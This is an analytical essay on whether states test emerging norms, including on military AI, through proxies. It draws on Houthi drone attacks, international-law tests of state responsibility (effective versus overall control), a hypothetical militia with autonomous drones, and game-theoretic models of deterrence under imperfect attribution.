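# Do states test norms on AI use through proxies? Evidence from drones, cyber operations and chemical weapons

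## What it would mean to probe a norm through a proxy

States often act abroad through proxies, which are armed groups, contractors, hackers or criminals that they support but do not officially command. Proxies are usually cheaper than regular forces and let a government deny its part in an attack. A state might also use a proxy to find out whether others will punish the use of a new capability, by letting the proxy use it first and watching what happens. Governments are now trying to agree on limits to the military use of artificial intelligence (AI), so if states do test new limits in this way, they are likely to do it with AI. An episode from the war in Yemen illustrates how hard it is to establish whether states use proxies for this purpose.

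In September 2016 the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls Yemen's capital, Sanaa, made their first recorded attack with an armed drone. They carried out ten such attacks in 2016 and 2017, all inside Yemen, using a one-way drone that probably came from Iran. They claimed none of these attacks, and first publicly claimed a drone attack in April 2018. *Six Houthi drone warfare strategies* (2024), a report by ACLED, which records political violence around the world, gives these figures and says the Houthis were "most likely testing out the new technology". The same facts would also fit an Iranian test of how other governments react when a militia acquires armed drones, so the sequence of events alone is not enough to decide between the two explanations.

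### Norms and proxies

A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is written into law. *Evading International Norms* (Búzás 2021) argues that governments can violate a human rights norm without technically breaking the law. Its examples are France's expulsion of Roma immigrants and the Czech practice of placing Roma children in schools for pupils with mild mental disabilities. Enforcement is anything others do to punish the violation of a norm, from public blame to sanctions, prosecution and force.

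An emerging norm is one that many states profess although its content, legal force or enforcement remains unsettled. One example is the principle of due diligence in cyberspace, which is roughly that a state ought to act against cyberattacks on another country if it knows, or should know, that someone is using its territory for them. *International law in cyberspace*, a 2019 paper from the Government of the Netherlands to the Dutch parliament, calls this a binding obligation. It also concedes that not all countries agree, and that what a state must do to comply is still debated.

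A proxy is an actor outside a state's official forces that acts with the support, direction or toleration of that state, its sponsor. The definition is broad because relationships between proxies and sponsors vary widely. In *The Role of Non-State Actors as Proxies in Irregular Warfare*, Mullins (2024) places proxies on a scale from autonomous through semi-autonomous to state-directed, and stresses that groups move along it over time. Mullins puts WikiLeaks, which in 2016 published material that Russian military intelligence had stolen from the Democratic National Committee, near the autonomous end. China's maritime militia, whose members keep their jobs as fishermen but train and operate with the navy and coast guard, is at the state-directed end.

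The Houthis are an awkward fit for the term "proxy". They govern much of Yemen's population, and ACLED's methodology note *Yemen Conflict* classes their troops as state forces, as it does those of the internationally recognised government. They count as a proxy in so far as Iran supplies and supports them, but that doesn't show how much of what they do is Iran's idea.

### Deniability and attribution

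Deniability is a state's ability to disclaim an act politically. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) distinguishes it from uncertainty, which depends on how confident observers are that they have identified the attacker. The attacker creates deniability, and it can survive even when that confidence is high. Hardly anyone doubted where the soldiers without insignia who appeared in Ukraine in 2014 came from. Iran denied any part in the 2019 attacks on Saudi oil facilities despite video evidence to the contrary.

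A state can make an act easy to disclaim by acting through a proxy or other deniable actor, or by using a weapon or method that offers deniability whoever uses it. Cyber operations are the usual example of such a method, and a common industrial chemical can serve the same purpose. Sukin and Hedgecock note that scholars have worried about armed forces using AI in this way, to shift blame for aggression.

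Cormac and Aldrich (2018) point out in *Grey is the new black* that many covert operations, including the CIA's failed landing at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, were apparent but not acknowledged. A denial can still be useful because it has several audiences. The sponsor's own public may believe it, and leaders may use it to escape constitutional accountability for a risky operation. The target often knows the truth, and the sponsor often needs it to, because covert pressure on a government works only if that government can guess where the pressure comes from.

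If nobody suspects a state of sponsoring an operation, the state learns very little about enforcement, since nobody knows whom to punish. A useful probe needs a target that has a fair idea of who is responsible and must decide how to respond. Even then, the sponsor learns only how others treat a *deniable* breach, which may be a poor guide to how they would treat an open one. In Sukin and Hedgecock's experiment with US military cadets, deniability made retaliation more likely but milder.

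Attribution means establishing who is responsible for an act, and the Dutch paper distinguishes three kinds. Technical attribution is investigators' factual finding about who probably carried out an operation and how sure they are. Political attribution is a decision to name an actor, publicly or privately, without necessarily attaching legal consequences. Legal attribution is the victim state's decision to hold another state responsible for breaching international law. If a proxy carried out the act, legal attribution generally requires that the sponsor had "effective control" over it, which funding alone does not establish.

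A government can know who sponsored a proxy and still not accuse them. It may want to avoid the pressure to respond that an accusation would bring, or its evidence may reveal how it gathers intelligence. A sponsor watching for a reaction therefore can't infer from silence that nobody knew about its role.

### From testing a commitment to testing a norm

A state probes a norm when it breaches the norm in a limited way, or comes close to breaching it, to learn how others will respond. For example, a state unsure whether others would enforce due diligence in cyberspace could leave a gang of hackers alone for a few months and see whether foreign governments did more than complain.

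The idea comes from the study of deterrence, the attempt to dissuade an opponent by threatening costs. Alexander George and Richard Smoke, in *Deterrence in American foreign policy* (1974), studied crises from the Berlin blockade of 1948 to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to find out how American deterrence had failed. As Levy (2008), in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, explains, they traced the failures to different judgements that a challenger can make about the defender's commitment:

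- If the commitment looks weak, the challenger simply takes what it wants and presents the defender with a fait accompli, as Germany did in the Rhineland in the 1930s.
- If the commitment is ambiguous, the challenger may try a limited, reversible probe. It creates a controlled crisis that forces the defender to clarify what it will and will not defend. Levy's examples are China's behaviour in the Taiwan Strait in 1954–55 and the building of the Berlin Wall in 1961.
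- If the commitment is unequivocal, the challenger may still hope to wear it down through controlled pressure, using some local advantage to persuade the defender that its options are few and its risks too great. The Berlin blockade is the standard case.

George and Smoke also argued that a challenger almost always needs to believe that it can calculate and control the risks. In nearly all their cases, the challenger tried to make sure of this before acting. A proxy could help because the sponsor can cut off supplies, disown the group or blame a rogue commander, all of which make a probe easier to reverse.

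Applying this idea to norms instead of commitments takes some care, though. A commitment comes from a specific party, so China in 1954 wanted to know what one government, in Washington, would do. A norm has many potential enforcers, most of which have promised nothing, so the silence of one is weak evidence of how the others would respond. A proxy complicates things further because it has its own aims, and any restraint or recklessness the target sees may reflect the proxy's limits rather than the sponsor's.

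Later writers have used the word more loosely. In 2011 A. Wes Mitchell and Jakub Grygiel described America's rivals as engaged in "hypothesis-testing" at the outer edge of American power, and Noonan (2013) applied the passage to China's newly expanded air defence zone in the East China Sea. Their *Predators on the Frontier* (The American Interest, 2016) argued that Russia, China and Iran had escalated because their first probes seemed to have succeeded. China, for example, had gone from harassing ships with unmarked fishing trawlers to building seven artificial islands. These probes tested American strength and will, and norms only incidentally. The argument also infers what the rivals believed largely from what they did next. The record would look much the same if the Chinese government had planned the islands all along and needed a few years to prepare. The Council on Foreign Relations'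 *Gray Zone Attacks Against U.S. Allies and Partners* is more guarded. It lists testing a victim's resolve as one thing a deniable campaign may have achieved, along with weakening infrastructure and putting proxy networks in place.

A state that probes a norm has not yet settled what it will do next, and the reaction will help it decide. Plenty of norm-breaking is not probing in this sense. A state that evades a norm, in Búzás's sense, looks for conduct that violates the norm but stays within the letter of the law. It would prefer that nobody reacted, and it has a legal answer ready if somebody does. Levy describes a similar tactic, "designing around" a deterrent threat. The United States and its NATO allies had made clear that they would meet a military attack on Berlin with force, so in 1958–59 the Soviet Union instead threatened to hand control of access to West Berlin to East Germany,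 and the wall followed in 1961. Other governments contest a norm openly, as some do when they deny that respect for sovereignty is a binding rule in its own right. Others ignore it because they want the result badly enough to accept whatever follows.

To probe a norm, a government must also act partly in order to learn. Every government that breaks a norm learns something about the consequences. If that were enough, every breach would be a probe, and calling a breach a probe would not help explain it.

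### Other reasons for using a proxy

Ordinary motives probably explain most uses of proxies. Sponsors may want to save money or limit political damage at home. Mullins observes that Russia does not report the casualties of private military companies such as the Wagner Group, although they tend to be far higher than the regular army's. Proxies also know local people and places, and some have skills or an audience that the state lacks. Russian military intelligence turned to WikiLeaks only after its own attempts to circulate the stolen documents had attracted no attention.

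A sponsor may also just want its ally to win. Drones helped the Houthis against an offensive backed by the United Arab Emirates in 2018, and if Iran wanted the Houthis to survive, that was reason enough to supply them. A sponsor may want to see how a weapon performs in battle, which is close to ACLED's interpretation of the first attacks, or to have a combat record to show foreign buyers.

Of the other explanations for using a proxy, limiting escalation is the most similar to probing. Mullins asks the reader to imagine Iranian soldiers, instead of Iranian-backed militias, attacking American bases in Iraq. The sponsor uses a proxy because it expects a milder response. Like a state probing a norm, it is thinking about enforcement, but it believes it already knows roughly what the response will be.

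Finally, the sponsor may not have chosen the act. Proxies sometimes jeopardise or derail their sponsors' campaigns. Outsiders can rarely tell how far the sponsor directed a particular attack, and as Sukin and Hedgecock point out, sponsors exploit this uncertainty by claiming that the proxy acted against their wishes.

A government can have more than one of these motives. It might send drones mainly to help an ally and still be keenly interested in the response. The probing hypothesis requires that this interest affected whether the government acted, or how, when or through whom it did so.

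### Five signs of probing

Since outsiders can seldom observe a motive directly, the case for probing has to rest on things that the rival explanations would not lead one to expect. There are five to look for:

1. The proxy uses the capability before the sponsor does so openly.
2. The sponsor could have carried out the act itself.
3. The act falls near the edge of an existing or emerging norm.
4. The sponsor expands the activity or stops it according to the response.
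5. Documents or testimony show that the sponsor intended to learn from the response.

Whether the sponsor or the proxy uses a weapon first helps to distinguish probing from routine military aid. If the sponsor's own forces already use the weapon openly, other governments have had a chance to object, so the sponsor has less to learn about their reactions by giving it to a proxy. But a state might well let a proxy go first because it wants to test the weapon in battle or advertise its arms industry.

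Evidence that the sponsor could have acted itself counts against the explanation that it used a proxy for its reach or special skill. The WikiLeaks case lacks this evidence, since Russian intelligence had tried to do the job itself and failed. Cost is harder to exclude, because a state may be able to act but unwilling to pay for it. The evidence doesn't count against a wish to limit escalation, which would give even a capable state a reason to hold back.

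An act near the edge of a norm may be a sign of probing, because most practical motives give a state no particular reason to act there. Engineers can test whether a drone flies straight on almost any target, and an ally under attack will use a new weapon where it helps most. A flagrant breach suggests that the state does not care about the norm. However, states that want to evade a norm or limit escalation also stay near the edge, so closeness does not rule out those motives. The sign is also easy to misuse when a norm is still emerging, because its edge is unsettled and an analyst who already suspects probing can draw it wherever the attack happened to fall.

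It is much stronger evidence of probing if the sponsor adjusts its proxy's activity to how other states respond. George and Smoke found that in nearly all their cases deterrence failed in stages, which warned the defender but also gave the challenger feedback it could use to refine its tactics. Few of the rival explanations predict such adjustment. If the sponsor is testing a weapon, the activity should follow the technical results, and if it is promoting arms sales, the activity should follow buyers' interest. A sponsor that has lost control of its proxy cannot adjust the activity, and one that ignores the norm has no reason to.

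But expansion after a weak response is not enough by itself to show probing. Houthi drone attacks multiplied from 2018, but ACLED dates the group's large-scale drone production to about the same time, so greater supply could explain the growth even if the group learned nothing about enforcement. A halt after a firm response is stronger evidence, and the evidence is stronger still if a sponsor stops where the response was firm and continues where it was soft. Even then, a state that only wants to limit escalation will also retreat when the consequences grow more serious. Timing can help to distinguish the two, because a prober should begin small and wait while the response takes shape before making its next move.

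This pattern seldom appears in full. Responses tend to come late and from several governments that disagree, so the sponsor has no single signal to follow. Selection is also a problem, because a probe that met a firm response may survive in the record only as a small, disputed incident with no follow-up, which historians have little reason to notice. George and Smoke chose their cases from failures of deterrence, so the best-known examples of probing come from a sample that leaves out clear successes.

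Documents and testimony are the only evidence that could exclude every rival explanation, including that the sponsor acted for some other reason and learned something along the way. Both are scarce. A government that plans to deny an operation has every incentive not to record its purpose. George and Smoke conceded that their own evidence was incomplete, partly because they had no access to the files of the authoritarian governments they studied. Testimony is easier to get, but former officials and defectors may remember more foresight than anyone had at the time. Archives do sometimes open, and Cormac and Aldrich note that files from the former Soviet bloc show that Soviet intelligence knew about many "secret" Western operations. That took decades, and for attacks made in the last ten years, the only evidence is usually the sponsor's visible conduct.

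## When the law holds a state responsible for its proxies

Sponsors rarely leave evidence of their motives, but their incentives are easier to study, and some come from international law. A state can fund, arm and train a militia without becoming legally responsible for the militia's crimes, although it may well be responsible for the help it gave. Using proxies can therefore give a state some legal protection, which it would not if the state had to answer for everything they did.

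### The articles on state responsibility

The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules in a series of articles. The articles are not a treaty, but governments and courts widely treat those on attribution as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed anything (Chen, Coco and colleagues, *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, 2025). Under the articles, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Private conduct is not normally attributable to a state, so a proxy's victim has to show that an exception applies.

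Article 4 covers state organs, such as armies, ministries and courts. A state is responsible for what its organs do, even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. A group that depends completely on the state and has no real autonomy also counts as an organ, even if the state leaves it off its official list. A proxy can also become an organ over time. The European Court of Human Rights held that separatist fighters in eastern Ukraine were Russian state organs once they had formally joined the Russian military hierarchy, as Chatham House recounts in a 2026 analysis of Russia's cyber proxies.

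Article 8 matters most for proxies. It covers people who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the conduct that broke the law. Instructions are the simplest case, as when an intelligence officer asks a hacker to shut down a particular power station and the hacker does so. Direction has received less attention from courts and scholars, but seems to mean continuing guidance that stops short of express orders. Two international courts have long disagreed about what counts as control.

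Under Article 11, a state also becomes responsible for conduct that it "acknowledges and adopts" as its own, but approval alone is not enough. In 2017 Vladimir Putin spoke of the theoretical possibility that patriotic Russian hackers had interfered in American elections. Chatham House thinks such remarks would probably not meet this test on their own. A clear endorsement of the hackers as part of a Russian state effort might have met it. The rule therefore gives a sponsor a legal reason to keep denying an operation, even when others already attribute it to that state.

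Under Article 16, a state that knowingly helps *another state* commit a wrongful act is responsible to the extent of its help, provided the act would also be wrongful if the helper committed it. The article does not apply to help for a militia, so a government could be complicit under it for sending weapons to a foreign army, but not for sending the same weapons to rebels fighting that army.

### Effective control and overall control

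In the 1980s the United States backed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's Sandinista government, and Nicaragua sued. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the American authorities had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the main contra force. Edgar Chamorro, one of its former leaders, said in an affidavit that the CIA had chosen or approved the force's political leaders. He also described tactical directives, including one in 1983 to spare farms and crops and one in 1984 to do the opposite.

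Nicaragua argued that the contras were mercenaries in American pay, so their killings and kidnappings were American acts. The Court held that American participation in financing, training and supplying the contras, choosing their targets and planning their operations was not enough by itself to make the United States responsible for the abuses, even if that participation was "preponderant or decisive". Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. The Court reasoned that the contras could well have committed such abuses without American control. They had also kept fighting after Congress ended military aid in 1984, which was evidence that they did not depend completely on American aid.

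The CIA also paid and supervised a smaller group of Latin American operatives, who attacked Nicaraguan ports and oil installations on its specific instructions. The Court did hold the United States responsible for those attacks.

Thirteen years later, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY, 1999) rejected the effective control test in the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes against non-Serb civilians in 1992. Some of the charges applied only if the war in Bosnia was international, which depended on whether the Bosnian Serb forces were acting for Yugoslavia, which then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro.

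The judges wanted a lower threshold for two reasons. They thought the purpose of the rules was to stop states from using private individuals for tasks that officials may not or should not perform, and then disowning them. They also found that earlier tribunals had required less. In one case from the Mexican civil war, an irregular auxiliary without uniform or insignia had killed an American, and the claims commission held Mexico responsible without asking whether anyone had ordered the killing.

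The ICTY therefore proposed different tests for different kinds of proxy. For an individual or a loose band, the state must have given specific instructions for the unlawful act or publicly approved it afterwards. For an organised group with a chain of command, the state need only have "overall control" of the group, which means it must help plan and supervise the group's military operations as well as provide money and equipment. The state is then responsible for the group's acts, even those it did not order or that went against its instructions.

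In its commentary on Article 8, the International Law Commission tried to reconcile the two courts by pointing out that the ICTY was judging the criminal guilt of individuals, whereas the earlier case was about the responsibility of a state. This is not entirely convincing, since the ICTY had considered that argument and rejected it on the grounds that whether a group is acting for a state is the same question in both kinds of case.

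The International Court of Justice returned to the issue in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007), usually known as *Bosnia v. Serbia*. Bosnia asked the Court to hold Serbia responsible for genocide, including the killing of more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica in 1995. The Court accepted that overall control might be a suitable test for deciding whether a war is international, but thought that using it to decide state responsibility stretched that responsibility too far. It kept the effective control test and applied it to each operation in which violations had allegedly occurred. It found that Serbia had not committed the genocide, either through its own organs or through people under its control.

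The effective control test requires the state to have controlled the particular operation, while the overall control test requires it to have controlled the group that carried it out. Chen and colleagues describe effective control as the majority position in the case law and literature, and the governments of Brazil, Ireland, the Netherlands and Norway have endorsed it for cyber operations. Supporters of overall control include some scholars and the International Committee of the Red Cross.

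### A militia with autonomous drones

Suppose a government gives autonomous drones to a militia in a neighbouring country, trains its members to use them and supplies target data. The militia is fighting the neighbour's army, and has its own commanders and other sources of money. Without an order from anyone in the supplying government, it launches a drone that hits a market and kills thirty civilians.

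The deaths alone do not prove a violation, because the laws of war allow some attacks on military targets that also kill civilians. But if this attack was indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful, is the supplier responsible for it?

Article 4 is unlikely to apply, because the militia makes its own decisions and has its own resources. The supplier gave no instructions for the strike, unless the target data was in effect a list of places to hit. The supplier also probably lacked effective control, which Chen and colleagues explain as controlling the specific operation from start to finish and being able to stop it. The supplier did roughly what the United States did for the contras, which the Court found insufficient.

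Whether the supplier is responsible under the overall control test depends on details that outsiders might never learn. Drones and training count only as support. If the supplier's officers sent one file of target data and let the militia decide how to use it, that also looks like support. If they updated the file every week and discussed with the militia's commanders what to attack next, they were helping to plan its operations. The supplier would then be responsible for the market strike, even if it had told the militia to keep away from markets.

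Article 11 would apply only if the supplier claimed the strike as its own, and Article 16 does not apply because the militia is not a state.

The drones' autonomy makes the example harder to judge than the case of the contras. A contra fighter who received a target from the CIA still had to find it and decide to attack. An autonomous drone may select its target by comparing what its sensors detect with a profile that the supplier's engineers wrote, which makes the supplier's contribution to the killing much more direct. A court might regard this as control of the operation, especially if the supplier could still change the profile or disable the drones remotely. Or it might treat the militia's choice to launch as decisive. The three judgments offer little guidance. Chen and colleagues warn that automated systems can obscure the human agency on which state responsibility has traditionally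 rested.

### What the supplier must do anyway

Even if the strike is not attributable to the supplier, handing over the drones is the supplier's own act. In *Nicaragua* the Court held that arming and training the contras involved the threat or use of force against Nicaragua, and that funding them was unlawful intervention in its affairs. On that reasoning, the neighbour in the example has a legal claim even before any drone is used. However, the Court also held that supplying arms to another state's opposition is not an "armed attack", the condition for using force in self-defence, so the neighbour could not bomb the supplier merely for sending the drones. It could take countermeasures, such as freezing the supplier's assets, which would normally be unlawful but are permitted in response to a prior wrong.

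The Geneva Conventions require states to respect their rules and to "ensure respect" for them. The Court took this to mean that a state must not encourage a proxy to violate them. It found that the United States had encouraged violations by producing a manual that advised the contras on how to "neutralize" judges, police and security officials. Chatham House reads the duty more broadly, as also forbidding states to aid or assist violations. A single strike on a market that the supplier did not foresee might not put it in breach. Sending more drones after the militia had hit several markets would be much harder to defend.

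Due diligence, by contrast, would apply if the militia launched the drones from the supplier's territory or ran their control servers there. The supplier would have to make reasonable efforts to stop the harm, but would not have to succeed. Chatham House reports that most states that have published their views on cyber operations regard due diligence as binding, but the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Israel and New Zealand do not accept it as customary law. Governments also disagree about whether the duty applies only when a state actually knows of the activity.

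Some treaties on particular subjects, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, go further. Morgan-Foster and Savoie (2007) explain in *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention* that Serbia was responsible under the Genocide Convention for failing to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, even though it was not liable for committing it.

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, forbids a state from authorising an arms transfer if it knows at the time that the recipient would use the arms for attacks directed at civilians or certain other war crimes. In other cases, the exporting state must assess the risk of serious violations and refuse if that risk is overriding. The treaty covers conventional arms including combat aircraft and missiles, but not training or target data. It has no general ban on arming non-state groups, and it binds only its parties, which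 do not include Iran, Russia or the United States.

A UN Security Council arms embargo is easier to apply. UN members must carry out the Council's binding decisions, so delivering drones to a militia under embargo is unlawful whatever the militia does with them. The Council imposed such an embargo on the Houthis in 2015.

A supplier that breaks any of these rules is responsible for sending the drones or for failing to prevent a crime, but not for the attack on the market itself, as it would be if its own air force had carried it out, and a sponsor could use this legal gap.

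### Whether sponsors use the gap

Some lawyers believe that sponsors exploit the difficulty of holding states responsible for their proxies. Chatham House describes this difficulty as one of the attractions of cyber proxies for Russia. Chen and colleagues write that states may intentionally keep the cyber operations they plan or facilitate below the threshold of effective control. Both claims are plausible, but they rest on the legal advantage to sponsors, which doesn't show why any particular government chose a proxy.

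Legal texts cannot show whether sponsors deliberately stay below the threshold for responsibility. A sponsor trying to do so would avoid written orders, let the militia choose its own targets and keep its officers away from the fighting, but a sponsor worried about secrecy or casualties would do much the same. It would be better evidence if sponsors had changed their behaviour after the law changed, for example by supervising their proxies less closely after the ICTY announced its lower threshold in 1999. Legal advice from inside a sponsoring government would be better still.

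There is also some reason to doubt that sponsors plan their operations around the Article 8 threshold, because they have little reason to do so if they expect no legal claim. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and a state accused of sponsoring hackers is unlikely to accept it. Outside court, according to Chatham House, governments have publicly blamed other states for many cyber operations, but none has explicitly tied such an accusation to a violation of international law. Governments may fear retaliation or want to keep their own options open.

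Even if a sponsor did design its support to fall short of effective control, that would be closer to evading the law than to probing it. The International Court of Justice explained in 1986 what a state can do for rebels without being responsible for their crimes, and reaffirmed the test in 2007, so a government's lawyers can tell it where the line is. A sponsor could learn more where the law is unsettled, such as whether other states would treat supplying target data for an autonomous weapon as control of the strike, or whether states that call due diligence binding would respond to a breach.

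### How high the threshold should be

One argument for a high threshold is that a state should answer for its own choices and not for everything done by the groups it supports. A mistake can also have severe consequences, because attribution allows the attacked state to take countermeasures and, if the proxy's attack is grave enough, to go to war in self-defence. A government under attack has to judge a proxy's chain of command quickly, often from intelligence that it cannot share or fully check. If it must show that the sponsor controlled the particular operation, it is less likely to start a war on weak evidence.

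That argument is strongest where the response would involve force, but even there a high threshold is not a complete safeguard. Chatham House notes that some argue a victim may use force against the proxy itself if the state where it is based is unwilling or unable to stop it. This could lead to war without anyone attributing the attack to a state. States could also accept overall control as the test for compensation or asset freezes, while insisting on effective control before anyone used force against a sponsor.

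The case for a lower threshold is that the effective control test gives sponsors a reason not to supervise their proxies. A government that vets every strike, perhaps to protect civilians, comes closer to legal responsibility than one that supplies weapons without asking how they will be used. The overall control test would reduce this problem but not remove it, since a sponsor could still avoid responsibility by sending weapons and staying out of the planning.

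A lower threshold might also cover fewer proxies than its supporters hope. Chatham House notes that the present tests date from a time when proxies fought with guns and tanks, which usually only states could provide. A criminal gang can now rent ransomware without any government's help, so even overall control would be hard to prove. Chen and colleagues add that the ICTY devised its test for organised armed groups, and many hacker collectives are too loosely organised to qualify. They consider it premature to say that overall control has become a special rule for cyberspace.

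Changing the rule would be slow because the states that benefit from it would have to agree. In UN talks on cyber security from 2021 to 2025, states disagreed on the more basic question of whether to apply existing law or negotiate new binding rules (Gronke and Steinbrecher 2026, *International law*). Chatham House thinks it may be more fruitful to hold states responsible for harbouring and inciting hackers on their territory. That would do less about a militia that operates abroad, like the one in the example. The overall control test also makes most sense for this kind of proxy, because it has a chain of command and relies on its sponsor for weapons and data.

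## Models of deterrence when the attacker is uncertain

Other governments can impose sanctions on a sponsor or expel its diplomats without proving effective control, if they are fairly sure who was behind an attack and are willing to act. A government considering using a proxy therefore has to guess how likely others are to trace the attack back to it and how they would respond. Game theorists have modelled this problem, mostly for cyberattacks.

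### One defender and several suspects

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike, and that attacker decides whether to take it. The defender does not observe what happened but receives a signal, which represents all its evidence, such as which systems failed, where the servers were and how the code was written. The defender then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

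The signal can mislead the defender in three ways. In a detection failure, the defender misses a real attack. Iranian engineers blamed faulty parts and incompetence while the Stuxnet worm was wrecking their centrifuges. In a misidentification, the defender blames the wrong attacker. In 1998 the US Department of Defense at first attributed intrusions into its networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In a false alarm, the defender perceives an attack that never happened. An apparent Russian attempt on the Democratic Party's voter database in 2018 was a simulation by hackers whom the party's Michigan branch had hired.

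An attacker gains x from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains y from retaliating against the guilty party, but loses 1 − y if it hits an innocent one. The attacker knows x and the defender knows y, but each knows only the range of values that the other's might take. The defender retaliates against a suspect if y is greater than the probability that the suspect is innocent. If y is 0.25, for example, the defender must be more than 75% sure that the suspect is guilty.

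The attacker compares x with how much attacking would raise its risk of retaliation. This increase may be small, because a defender that makes mistakes sometimes punishes states that did nothing. Poor attribution therefore weakens deterrence both by letting some attackers escape punishment and by reducing the benefit of not attacking.

### Why one attacker emboldens the others

The defender's suspicions depend partly on the evidence and partly on how often it expects each suspect to attack. Suppose North Korea becomes more aggressive. When the defender next sees an ambiguous attack, it will suspect North Korea more and everyone else less. The others then run a smaller risk of retaliation for their own attacks, so they attack more often too. Baliga and colleagues prove that if any one attacker becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less, and usually all of them attack more.

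They see the same logic in Russia's cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses for the attack, and North Korea was already a prime suspect because of its earlier hack of Sony Pictures.

The attackers in the model have no ties to one another, but a similar argument applies to a sponsor and its proxy. If a militia often attacks without orders, investigators who trace a new attack to it can easily explain the attack without involving the sponsor. A militia that acted only on orders would give its sponsor much less cover.

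### When better attribution weakens deterrence

Most improvements in attribution strengthen deterrence. Reducing false alarms always helps, for instance, as does detecting more attacks that the defender can attribute to the right attacker. But Baliga and colleagues found two kinds of improvement that can weaken deterrence.

Pursuing certainty about attacks can weaken deterrence. In one model's example, a North Korean attack produces suspicious traffic from North Korean servers three-quarters of the time, and the same traffic appears a quarter of the time when nobody has attacked. Under the assumed payoffs, North Korea attacks at one in four opportunities, and the United States retaliates after two-thirds of these alarms. American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Koreans use, which they can find in a quarter of attacks. Finding the snippet makes them certain, but when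 it is missing, the traffic is less convincing than before, because a real attack might have contained it. The United States now retaliates after only a third of the alarms without a snippet, and North Korea attacks at one in three opportunities.

The other is better detection without better identification. Suppose Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, then improves its sensors and detects them all, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Iran can no longer be confident that attacks that look Saudi are Saudi, so it stops retaliating for them. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking more. Iran then becomes unsure about attacks that look Israeli too, until it retaliates against nobody and Israel and Saudi Arabia attack whenever they can.

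These examples prove only that better attribution can backfire. Nobody has measured the numbers that determine how often it does. But the Iranian example resembles a common difficulty with proxies, since an intelligence service may get better at spotting militia attacks without getting better at telling which ones a foreign government ordered.

### What commitment adds

Once an attack has happened, it is too late to deter it, so a defender deciding whether to retaliate weighs only the benefit of hitting the right target against the risk of hitting the wrong one. A defender that could commit to a response beforehand would also consider the attacks its threat would prevent. Baliga and colleagues show that such a defender retaliates more after some signals, and that no attacker then attacks more often than it would without the commitment.

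However, the defender should not retaliate more after every signal. In one example, it may see a strong signal of an attack or an ambiguous signal that is equally likely whether or not anyone attacked. Without commitment, it retaliates half the time after either signal, but with commitment it retaliates three-quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the ambiguous one. Retaliating after the ambiguous signal deters nobody, because a state is just as likely to suffer retaliation if it does not attack. Baliga said in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) that "when there's a lot of noise, you might actually want to back off".

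A wider choice of responses can also weaken deterrence. If the defender acquires a milder way to retaliate, it may use it when unsure who attacked, where it would otherwise have used something harsher, and attackers will expect this. This is a concern with proxies because deniable attacks tend to draw milder retaliation, as Sukin and Hedgecock found.

### What a probe teaches: an illustration

In this model the attackers are unsure how willing the defender is to retaliate, but they act only once, so they cannot use what they learn. A probing state, by contrast, acts, watches the response and then decides what to do next. The following illustration shows what it could learn, using assumed numbers that keep the arithmetic simple.

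In a simple model, a government wants to know whether others will enforce a new norm against using a certain weapon. The enforcers are either firm or weak, and the government thinks each is equally likely. Firm enforcers punish every breach they attribute to the government, and weak ones never punish. Firm enforcers attribute a breach to the government 95% of the time if it uses the weapon directly, but only 40% of the time if it uses a proxy.

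Of 1,000 governments in this position, 500 would face firm enforcers and 500 would face weak ones. If they all used the weapon directly, the 500 facing weak enforcers would go unpunished, and so would 25 of those facing firm ones. An unpunished government could therefore put the chance that it faces firm enforcers at 25 in 525, or about 5%. If they all used proxies, 300 of the governments facing firm enforcers would go unpunished, along with all 500 facing weak ones. The chance of firm enforcers would then be 300 in 800, or 37.5%, which is not far below the 50% the government started with.

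A sponsor that wants to be surer can have the proxy use the weapon again.

| Uses of the weapon | Chance of at least one punishment | Chance that enforcers are firm, if there was none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 direct | 47.5% | 4.8% |
| 1 by proxy | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| 2 by proxy | 32.0% | 26.5% |
| 3 by proxy | 39.2% | 17.8% |
| 4 by proxy | 43.5% | 11.5% |
| 6 by proxy | 47.7% | 4.5% |

An attacker learns about as much from six unpunished uses by a proxy as from one unpunished direct use, and runs almost exactly the same risk of punishment. The same relation holds for other numbers. Let q be the initial chance that the enforcers are firm, and P the chance of at least one punishment over the series. If no punishment comes, the chance that they are firm falls to (q − P) / (1 − P). The rate of attribution and the number of uses affect this result only through P. An unpunished use is informative only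 to the extent that the enforcers could have punished it, so a proxy that makes punishment less likely also makes its absence less informative to the same degree.

So if proxies are good for probing, there must be another reason. The penalty may be milder. If enforcers would impose a penalty of 100 for direct use but only 30 for use by a proxy, using a proxy lowers the expected penalty from 47.5 to about 14 for the same amount learned. The penalty may also fall on the proxy, as when the victim bombs a militia's depots and leaves its sponsor alone.

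A proxy also lets the sponsor take a smaller risk with each use and stop early. A sponsor that would go ahead openly once the chance of firm enforcers fell below 20% needs only three unpunished proxy uses, with a 39% risk of being punished during them. It can also give up at the first punishment. But this works only if the response to each use arrives before the next one. If the proxy attacks six times before anyone reacts, and firm enforcers punish each attack they attribute, the sponsor can expect an average of 1.2 punishments, compared with 0.475 for one direct use.

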